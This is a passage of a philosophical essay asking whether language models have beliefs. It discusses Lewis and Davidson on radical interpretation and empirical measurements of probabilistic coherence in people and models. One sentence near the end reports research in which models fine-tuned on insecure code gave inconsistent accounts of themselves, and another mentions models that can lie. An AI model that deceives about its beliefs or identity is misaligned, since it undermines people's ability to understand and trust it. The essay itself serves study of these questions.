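The other four principles involve Karl's language. The Principle of Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules, like the four rules that Davidson's interpreter might propose for the woman at the window. The Triangle Principle requires Karl's attitudes to be the same whichever language we use to describe them. If "Plira" means that it is raining, and Karl has a credence of 0.6 in what "Plira" expresses, then he has a credence of 0.6 that it is raining.

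The Principle of Truthfulness connects what a person's words mean with his desires and his beliefs about other speakers. Lewis imagined Karl speaking something like Pig Latin and saying "Ionlay!" If we take this to mean that a lion is present, we should also take Karl to want not to say it unless there is a lion, and to believe that the people he talks to have the same desire. He should believe that a lion is present when he hears someone else say it, believe that others respond in the same way, and have suitable expectations about what they expect of him. Lewis had described such patterns elsewhere as conventions of truthfulness.

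Under the Manifestation Principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. If we could get him to say "Plira", he should normally have a high credence in what it expresses. Lewis made an exception for a subject with a special reason for deception or secrecy. The interpreter therefore can't simply read Karl's beliefs off his speech, since she needs to know something about what he wants before she can tell whether to trust what he says. (People who search a language model's activations for its beliefs are often worried about the same possibility.)

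Lewis thought that some of the six items on his list might be redundant and that he might have missed others.

### Language first or attitudes first

An interpreter could apply the principles in more than one order, and Lewis compared three methods. One borrows as much as possible from Davidson and starts with speech. The interpreter tentatively gives Karl the beliefs that Charity suggests and uses them to set aside the occasions when he might have a reason to lie. From what he is disposed to say the rest of the time, she works out which of his own sentences he believes. She then adjusts the beliefs and the sentence meanings she has attributed to him together, much as Davidson's interpreter did with "Plira", to balance charitable beliefs against simple rules. She waits until then to work out his desires from his behaviour as a whole. If her revised picture of Karl changes her view of when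 he is lying, she repeats the steps until her answers stop changing.

Lewis doubted that this method was adequate. It does not use Truthfulness, and it uses Rationalization to work out Karl's desires but not his beliefs. When Karl picks up the umbrella, for instance, his action should be evidence of his credence in rain as well as of how much he minds getting wet. Lewis suspected that the problem as Davidson posed it might have many very different solutions even if the full problem does not. Davidson's unified theory of 1980 partly answers this complaint because it recovers credences from preferences, but its interpreter still starts with preferences among sentences.

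Lewis was inclined to favour starting with the attitudes. The interpreter first uses Charity and Rationalization to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language, and treats his speech as just more behaviour. She could do this even if Karl never spoke. She then uses Truthfulness and Generativity to find out what his sentences mean, and the Triangle Principle to restate his attitudes in his own language. Manifestation should need no separate step, because the other principles imply it.

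If neither order worked, the interpreter could try every complete solution and keep those that best satisfied all six principles together. This would be hopeless for a real investigator, but Lewis's interpreter has no limits on her time or intelligence. Lewis considered the choice of method a side issue, since the correct solution is the same however she looks for it.

### Defining belief and finding believers

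The principles get their authority from what Lewis called our general theory of persons, which philosophers often call folk psychology. He thought this theory defines belief, desire and meaning, so something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles. In his view, the theory also makes the empirical claim that human beings, with certain exceptions, have such a system. He thought this claim so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

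Lewis's definition implies that if Karl has beliefs, they more or less conform to the principles. It does not guarantee that he has any, just as the definition of a square root does not guarantee that every whole number has a whole-number square root (9 has one, but 10 does not). Whether Karl has beliefs depends on whether the physical facts about him allow a solution, so presuming that he is rational cannot show that he has them. The same would be true of a language model, and the long experience that confirms Lewis's empirical claim is experience of human beings.

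Lewis argued that because everyone uses the concept of belief, everyone must also share the principles that define it. A scientific discovery that went beyond common sense would, in his view, be about something other than belief. He saw decision theory as a systematic statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, so he thought it stayed within common sense. People need not be able to recite the principles. In a 1973 letter quoted in *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), Lewis wrote that it would be enough if an ordinary person could recognize them, once explained, as something he had believed all along.

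As a result, Lewis's account depends more than Davidson's on how people actually attribute beliefs. Davidson said he was not trying to explain how people understand each other in real life. But if people do not tacitly rely on anything like Charity and Rationalization, Lewis's principles do not define their concept of belief, and his account does not support premise 1 of the parity reply.

Lewis also accepted that several compromises could do equally well when no solution fits perfectly, which would leave Karl's attitudes partly indeterminate. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two solutions could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a "credo", and it is hardly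 an argument, since it treats any counterexample as proof that the list of principles is incomplete. He later added a preference for interpretations in terms of natural properties over artificial ones, as Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality*.

### Common misreadings

Elliott argues that critics often attack a theory Lewis did not hold. He draws on Lewis's later papers and letters, and admits that the 1974 paper encourages many of these misreadings.

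Elliott finds no passage in which Lewis said that we should make Karl as rational as possible given his evidence and behaviour, though many philosophers read him that way. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) described folk psychology as a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality", since everybody knows that people overlook things and make fallacious inferences. If Karl takes his umbrella on a clear day, we can put it down to habit without inventing a hidden fear of rain. The parity reply likewise needs only the modest presumption that people are more or less rational. Requiring a language model to be perfectly coherent before it can have beliefs would hold it to a stricter standard than Lewis applied to Karl.

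Some critics also treat Charity and Rationalization as independent constraints. On their reading, Charity ranks interpretations by Karl's evidence, Rationalization ranks them by his behaviour, and the correct interpretation is the best compromise between the two rankings. Elliott objects that this leaves out how Karl would behave if his evidence were different. Karl might fear clowns all his life without ever meeting one, because fearing clowns is partly a disposition to run away from them.

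The same kind of disposition would help with the umbrella. Suppose Karl's credences would match the forecast, and that he would leave the umbrella at home after a forecast of 10% but take it after a forecast of 30%. Let w be how bad getting wet would be for him, on a scale where carrying the umbrella counts as 1. Leaving the umbrella makes sense at 10% only if 0.1w is no more than 1, so w is at most 10. Taking it makes sense at 30% only if 0.3w is at least 1, so w is at least about 3.3. Karl could have these dispositions without ever seeing either forecast, so an interpreter who considered only his actual evidence and actions could miss them.

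A further criticism is that the interpreter must know what Karl perceives before she can apply Charity. From the physical data she can learn what light reached his eyes, but not that he saw a weather forecast. If his expectations influence what he sees, she may need to know his beliefs already. Elliott replies that she should solve for his experiences and his beliefs together. A state that round things typically cause in Karl is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, unless it fails to produce the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from that experience. Elliott concedes that Lewis never gave a complete account of how experience reduces to physical facts, but adds that nobody else has either.

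Lewis's interpreter has Karl's evidence as well as his preferences, so Lewis never needed preferences alone to determine a single set of credences. Others think he relied on a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by credences and utilities. These conditions are often unrealistic, so Lewis's theory would be in trouble if Karl had to meet them. Elliott points out that they are usually stronger than decision theory requires. Mathematicians and philosophers added some of them to get a single set of credences from preferences alone.

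Elliott also denies that we can infer preferences directly from choices. He imagines Karl on a bicycle, with another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. Karl would rather change lanes than carry on, and rather carry on than stop. But if he finds that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice does not reveal what he preferred a moment earlier, because losing the option gave him new evidence.

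### What Karl's insides add

Critics have also read Lewis as saying that to have beliefs is just to behave in certain ways in response to evidence. This is an easy mistake to make from the 1974 paper, because none of its six principles mentions Karl's brain, even though the interpreter knows about every particle in it. Elliott quotes a 1991 letter in which Lewis called the paper "too behaviouristic". In 1994 Lewis warned readers that it had begun as a conversation with Davidson and had conceded too much to him.

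By then Lewis could put the difference more clearly. A behaviourist interprets the subject by looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what the subject is disposed to do. Lewis proposed to interpret an inner state instead, namely Karl's system of beliefs and desires. We work out its content by asking which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of the behaviour it tends to cause. On this view, beliefs are real causes inside the person. Lewis left it open whether the state divides into separate parts for separate beliefs.

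This does not make him a typical representationalist. Elliott compares the contents of beliefs with the numbers we assign to temperatures. One thing is hotter than another whether or not anyone has a thermometer, and we use numbers to keep track of such relations. Similarly, Karl's inner states have causes and effects, which we keep track of by labelling the states with propositions, but a state does not have its effects because it contains a proposition.

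Lewis rejected Davidson's view that an interpreter could learn everything a speaker believes from how she would behave. He thought a totally and incurably paralysed person could have a rich mental life but no dispositions to behave. Davidson's interpreter would have no evidence of that person's beliefs, but Lewis's could look for inner states that normally play the role of beliefs in other people. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) had added this comparison with Karl's kind to the theory.

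If we posed Lewis's problem for a computer, as Chalmers has since done, the data would therefore include a language model's activations. But on Lewis's account, an inner state is a belief because of its normal causes and effects, and finding a coherent pattern in the activations is not enough to establish either.

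## How people attribute beliefs, and how coherent people and models are

On Lewis's account, premise 1 of the parity reply requires that people attribute beliefs by something like Charity and Rationalization. Psychologists have tested this by showing people how an agent moves and asking what it wants and believes.

### Working backwards from movements

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible goals. They stopped the animation at various points and asked how likely each goal was. They then compared the answers with the output of a computer model that infers the goal from the route by assuming the figure plans more or less rationally. The output of the best version of the model had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average judgments.

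Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*. Their animations show a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spaces, and a building blocks the student's initial view of the farther one. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck until he sees the Lebanese truck in the other space, then turns back to the Korean one. Observers tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although no Mexican truck appears.

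Suppose an observer initially thinks each truck is equally likely to be the student's favourite and expects him to act sensibly most of the time.

| Favourite | Chance he walks past the Korean truck | Chance he turns back at the Lebanese truck | Product | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

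The products add up to 0.9, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The psychologists' model does this calculation for many combinations of desires and credences at once, and assumes that the student revises his credences correctly as he sees more of the scene. The correlation between its ratings and people's was above 0.9 for both desires and beliefs.

The student in the model has coherent credences by construction, so the fit gives some support to all of premise 1, including the part about coherence. The support is weak because someone looking for a food truck has little opportunity to contradict himself, so a model with coherence built in would fit well even if observers never presumed coherence.

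Infants seem to expect sensible action too. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle, then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference.

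In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead in front of 14-month-olds. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants copied her, but only 21% did when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers proposed that the infants assumed an adult with free hands must have some reason to use her head. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) argued that the blanket had distracted the infants. On either reading, these studies concern whether an action is a good way to reach a goal, not whether beliefs are coherent.

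### Simulation and the principle of humanity

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought instead that we understand other people by simulation. We imagine being in their place and attribute to them whatever we find ourselves thinking there. According to Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003), Goldman found the principle of charity implausible because we easily attribute false or even inconsistent beliefs to people. People miss the consequences of what they believe, and may be psychologically unable to do otherwise.

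Simulation can also explain the food truck case. An observer might imagine walking past the Korean truck herself and ask what would have made her do it. The two explanations make different predictions when the observer's own thinking is incoherent. If a puzzle reliably leads her to contradict herself, an observer who simulates other people will expect them to contradict themselves too, whereas one who presumes they are coherent will not.

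Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), also relies on similarity. An interpreter who follows it chooses the interpretation on which the other person's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world in ways as similar as possible to our own. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man in view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a real martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who only wanted to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter concludes that Paul has made a mistake about the man in front of him, as any of us might have.

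Lewis's version of charity is already close to this, since it attributes to Karl the mistakes we would have made in his place. For people, the change makes little difference to premise 1, because if we are largely coherent, presuming that someone resembles us means presuming that they are largely coherent too.

It matters more to premise 2, the demand for equal treatment, because a critic who accepts simulation or humanity can name a relevant difference between people and models. We presume that other people are coherent because we have reason to think their minds work like ours, and a language model's may not. Defenders of the parity reply then have to show that models are about as coherent as people, which researchers can measure.

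Jackman's defence of charity against Goldman doesn't support Premise 1. On Jackman's account, charity in its original form is about what a speaker's words refer to, once we know which sentences the speaker holds true. This makes it compatible with simulation: we may use simulation to predict what a hiker who meets a bear will believe, and charity to help settle what the hiker means by "bear". Jackman adds that Davidson conflated this principle with a separate requirement of rationality. Premise 1 depends on that requirement, which Jackman's defence doesn't cover.

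### How incoherent people are

The best-known demonstration of human incoherence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, but the fallacy has persisted through many attempts to remove such misunderstandings.

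People also commit the conjunction fallacy outside the Linda problem. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked Americans how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win certain states and combinations of states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reanalysed the answers of 553 respondents. In 58.5% of their judgments about two results together, people rated the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts. In over a third of those cases, they rated it as more likely than both parts.

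Their answers also broke a simpler rule. The probabilities a person gives for Trump winning a state and for Biden winning it should add up to 1, but the totals were off by 0.248 on average, even though the questions came in the same block. For two states there are four possible pairs of winners, whose probabilities should also add up to 1. Those totals were off by 1.25 on average, which is worse than the error of 1 that someone would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

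### Degrees of incoherence

Incoherence comes in degrees, and bets give one way to measure it. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A should regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in not-A, she should regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. If she buys both, she pays 1.20 and gets back 1 whether or not A is true, so she is certain to lose 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that a Dutch book is possible exactly when credences break the axioms of probability.

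Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a score, the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per unit staked. They show that the score equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any single credence. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.1, since lowering each by 0.1 makes them coherent.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Certain loss on two tickets | Score |
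| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

We can still make sense of the person in the third row. She is roughly undecided about A, and we expect her to turn down a bet on either side at a price of 0.8. The person in the last row would accept both bets at that price, and it is hard to say what she thinks about A. In the election study, people's average error about a single state corresponds to a score of about 0.12 on the same scale, slightly worse than the third row.

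### How much irrationality belief can survive

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people lack the ability to reason well. Cohen held that our standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions, so those intuitions cannot all be wrong. Cohen attributed apparent errors to carelessness, gaps in education, or experimenters applying the wrong standard.

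Stephen Stich, in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), replied that people might go on endorsing a bad rule however long they reflected on it. Many gamblers, for example, sincerely think that a run of reds makes black more likely. Stich also thought that our ability to attribute beliefs to someone is limited by how closely they resemble us, as in Grandy's principle. If so, we can readily recognize an irrational person's beliefs, provided their irrationality is of a familiar kind.

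Christopher Cherniak took a position between these in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A believer must draw some of the sound conclusions that follow from her beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all. Cherniak pointed out that nobody could do all of this, so a requirement of perfect coherence would leave no believers of any kind. Suppose a computer checks beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false, and checks each one in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would by now have checked about 138 independent beliefs.

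Either Cherniak's position or Stich's is enough for the parity reply, because each implies that the in-principle version of the incoherence objection, that nothing inconsistent has beliefs, is false. Cohen defends human rationality differently, by distinguishing the ability to reason from the errors people make in using it. A defender of language models could draw the same distinction, so it matters whether a model's contradictions are occasional slips or persist however one asks the question.

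### From human-like errors to better ones

Early measurements suggested that models were incoherent in much the same way as people. In January 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

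P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

For both people and models, the sums with more plus signs than minus signs came out above zero. One theory of the human errors, the Bayesian Sampler, explains this without supposing that the underlying credences are incoherent. On this theory, we estimate a probability by recalling a few examples and then, because the sample is small, move the estimate towards 0.5. Suppose we report each credence as 0.8 times its value plus 0.1. Coherent credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become reports of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, so 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5, which is zero, becomes 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.5, which is 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths thought that something similar might explain the models' answers. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was perfectly coherent.

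Coherence also concerns how credences change with evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, gave models texts such as "My favourite author is", and recorded the probabilities of continuing with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare". They then inserted the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and recorded the probabilities again. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio between the two names should change by a factor of

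P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)

and they measured this factor separately, from how probable the model found the sentence after each name. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes, on a logarithmic scale. It rose with size, from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion.

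All the models changed their probabilities too little. For that Qwen model, evidence that should multiply the ratio by 4 would typically have multiplied it by about 2. The models were small and had been trained only to continue text, and their probabilities concern what an imaginary speaker will write next. Imran and colleagues themselves doubt whether such numbers capture the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

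In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a conversation gets longer. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option could count as correct, so that a model would not look inconsistent merely because it was bad at the task. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. This training also led to more failures of logic, so a model's answers may look consistent even when its beliefs are not.

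### Measurements of recent models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether the probabilities given by seven recent models obey the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 0.7 chance of being careful, and its report has a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and a 0.4 chance if it isn't. The chance that the report is true is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, giving the model only the source's track record or similar evidence, and compared the model's direct estimate that the report was true with the value calculated from its other answers. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near one half.

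Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, which helps to tell slips from settled contradictions. Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average discrepancy. GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's included errors that persisted across wordings on particular questions. Cohen's allowance for careless slips would therefore excuse more of GLM's discrepancy than Gemini's. Even GPT-6.1 Sol had a small persistent inconsistency.

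Other tests found less coherence. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of future political, economic and social events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers were open to a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation that would keep their answers consistent across conversations. However, their count treats tiny and large violations alike, and Potash's results show that answers from separate conversations can agree closely when each conversation contains the same evidence.

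Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of models' incoherence by asking 15 models for the probabilities of various share-price movements, one event per conversation. Incoherence scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse. People's error in the election study corresponds to a score of 0.12, but that score covers two events and the models' scores cover 14. Adding events can raise the score but not lower it. By this rough comparison, the best model was far more coherent than people are, but the worst may not have been.

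Good results on famous puzzles such as the Linda problem are less informative, because a model may have learned about them from its training text without becoming coherent in general. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never committed the conjunction fallacy in 50 items, and none of the five models tested did so in more than 10% of items. But in a test of whether judged probabilities move consistently in one direction as a dose increases, about 30% of the comparisons went the wrong way.

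### Whether coherence is required of models at all

Before we call a model incoherent, we might ask whether it ought to be coherent. A toaster isn't irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that these standards apply to some language models, as they do to people, but not to others.

Their argument starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. If I am not a chef, it is a mistake for me to believe that I am one, but not to imagine it. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match its training data. An internal state that represents the world falsely may serve this purpose perfectly well, so it isn't a belief. We also shouldn't expect such a model to be coherent, because it learns from internet text in which people contradict one another, whereas we learn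 from a world that contains no contradictions.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, later training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's states the further purpose of being true, and those states can then count as beliefs. An argument by the philosopher James Joyce shows why such beliefs should be coherent. We can measure how far credences are from the truth by squaring each error and adding the squares. With credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. With coherent credences of 0.5 in both, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whichever claims turn out to be true.

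Hofweber and colleagues also propose a definition of a model's credences. We ask the model whether a proposition is true, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", counting similar expressions such as "indeed" and "never". If the model gives 0.45 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and the rest to evasive answers, its credence is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The definition doesn't force the credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1, so models can fail the test. As they acknowledge, the definition doesn't work for a model that can lie. A probe would be most useful for that kind of model.

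This is a more serious attempt than most to name a difference that matters for premise 2, but it mainly separates one kind of model from another. Nearly all the assistants people use have had further training that rewards answers for seeming true to human raters. Hofweber and colleagues concede that this may not be close enough to rewarding truth, and add that our own senses raise a similar problem. An interpretationist can also reject the starting point. The models Imran and colleagues tested had only learned to predict text, yet the larger ones revised their probabilities more coherently. If such a pattern is good enough to predict what a system will do, an interpretationist doesn't need to ask what its states are for.

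### Whether incoherence separates models from people

Imannezhad and colleagues made the most direct comparison by putting the election questions to GPT-5. They ran it 553 times, each time describing one of the human participants and asking for quick, intuitive answers.

| | People | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error for one state (chances should add up to 1) | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error for two states (four chances should add up to 1) | 1.250 | 0.001 |
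| "And" judgments containing a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgments containing a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The near-perfect figures in the first row overstate GPT-5's coherence. It had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could calculate Biden's chance in Ohio by subtracting Trump's from 100. People had the same questions in one block but did not do this. GPT-5 may also have had information about who won, although it was told to answer as if the election had not yet happened. But it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, where Biden won, so it was not just repeating the results.

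A critic could fall back on the claim that thinkers must respond properly to evidence, which Stoljar and Zhang concluded ChatGPT fails to do. Filbry and colleagues tested this by giving models a series of measurements of invented classes of protein and comparing the models' probabilities with the correct ones. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. When the stronger models could first work through the problem in writing, their answers were almost exactly right, as long as the calculation had a straightforward solution. Few people could do as well without a calculator. These results greatly weaken the claim that models fail to respond to evidence, though they do not show that the models think.

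How coherent an agent must be for us to attribute beliefs to it depends on our purpose in doing so. In a blog post, Wilder describes a scale from agents whose behaviour in one situation reveals nothing about their behaviour in the next to agents that follow the axioms perfectly. Talk of belief is useless for agents at the bottom of the scale, and neither people nor models reach the top. Yamin and colleagues make the related point that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities.

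Smolin and Wilder's single-number test roughly indicates where models fall on this scale. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet at given odds. They used the probabilities that highly capable models stated to predict those models' decisions, and the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions. These models still answered some equivalent questions differently, but much less often than weaker models did.

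All of this evidence comes from answers, and a probe's readings of a model's activations might be more coherent or less. Still, incoherence now fails as an objection to models in general, on the evidence as well as in principle, though it has force against particular models. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked various models 175 questions 20 times each and looked for combinations of answers that no single agent could sincerely endorse. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that contradictions were unlikely to come from ambiguity or indifference. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow set of bad examples often did. One of these, trained to write insecure computer code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself in 20 answers to "Who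 are you?", whereas the model it was built from gave the same account every time.

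## Whether presuming rationality begs the question

Good scores on coherence tests do not answer the circularity objection, because an interpreter who presumes coherence may find it whether or not the machine has beliefs. But interpreters also presume coherence in people, and whether that is circular depends on what kind of principle charity is.

On the constitutive reading of charity, rationality is part of what belief is. A state that bore no sensible relation to anything else a person thought or did would not be a belief, just as a shape with four sides is not a triangle. On the evidential reading, having beliefs and being rational are separate things. They may usually go together in people, but an interpreter who relies on this is assuming something that could be false.

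### Definitions and assumptions

Suppose we are looking for a prime number greater than 2. All such primes are odd, so we can ignore the even numbers. This presumes something about what we are looking for, but it isn't circular. It doesn't guarantee that we will find a prime, or that every number left is prime. Between 24 and 28, for example, it leaves only 25 and 27, and neither is prime. On the constitutive reading, coherence is likewise necessary for belief but not sufficient. Researchers can rule out incoherent candidates from the start, but they can't assume that whatever is left is a belief.

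On the evidential reading, charity is more like the rule that an oak grows one ring a year. We use the rule to work out an oak's age, but age and ring count are different things, so we need evidence that they match. Oaks with known planting dates provide that evidence for oaks, but not for a tree from a rainforest with no winter.

The parity reply is strong on the constitutive reading, according to which coherence is part of what belief is. This would be as true of a language model's beliefs as of a person's, so premise 2, the demand for equal treatment, needs no further defence. A critic can still argue that a model has no beliefs, but only by showing that it isn't coherent enough to have them.

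On the evidential reading, the parity reply still works against anyone who thinks we may never presume coherence when looking for beliefs, since we do so with people. But a critic can say that the presumption has proved reliable for people but not for models, just as counting one ring per year has for oaks but not for rainforest trees. Against this critic, the reply succeeds only if there is evidence that the presumption works for models too.

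### Who holds which reading

Davidson held the constitutive reading. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) cite his remark that belief is "in its nature veridical" as an example of a view on which nobody could have only a few beliefs. Lewis also built rationality into his definition of belief, but he thought it was an empirical question whether anyone meets it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that for interpretationists in general, once the hypothesis that a system has beliefs explains its behaviour well, there is no further question of whether it really has them. The system also needn't contain a particular internal state for each belief, so interpretationism, like Davidson's account, does not by itself justify presuming coherence in activations.

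Representationalists are more likely to favour the evidential reading, since they identify beliefs with internal states. An extreme representationalist might think that any mental state could be the only one a creature has. Cappelen and Dever point out that even this philosopher could expect the creatures we actually meet to have many connected states. But few representationalists hold such an extreme view. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, required mental representations to affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. This requirement makes some rationality part of what a belief is.

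Goldstein and Levinstein ask how language models would fare on each theory. An interpretationist attributes beliefs and desires together, so a model must behave as if it were pursuing goals in light of a view of the world. Agents that write software now do something like this when they break a task into parts, run tests and revise a plan that fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session may start with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have given the agents a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires may be instability, meaning that a model's behaviour can change with small changes in the prompt.

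Instability is also a problem for representationalists, because a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not have the causal role of a belief. But Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle. We have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but we can inspect everything that happens inside a model. On the evidential reading, defenders of machine belief therefore have more to show, but they also have a kind of evidence that interpreters of people have never had.

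The constitutive reading may make belief too easy to have. Lederman and Mahowald accept that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject the constitutive reading, on which the parity reply is strongest.

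### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers has proposed a way to discuss models without settling this dispute. In a Simons Foundation seminar and a paper, both titled *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the language models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer the same formula as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. He calls this position quasi-interpretivism.

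Quasi-beliefs can still explain what a model does, even if we take no view on whether it has a mind. If a coding assistant keeps searching the wrong folder for a file, we can say it quasi-desires to find the file and quasi-believes that the file is in that folder. We can then predict that it will look elsewhere once it sees a list of the folder's contents.

Finding quasi-beliefs by looking for an interpretation that fits is not circular, because a system has quasi-beliefs whenever such an interpretation fits it. The objection returns when someone claims that the system has beliefs and not only quasi-beliefs. People have quasi-beliefs too. Interpretationists think people's beliefs are nothing more than that, while those who hold the evidential reading think they are something more and will want to know whether models have it too.

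Chalmers also considers the reply that models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. He answers that a model needs only a core of consistency to be interpretable, although it will lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is too inconsistent. This seems right, and the measurements of recent models support it. On this view, a model could have quasi-beliefs about geography but none about itself.

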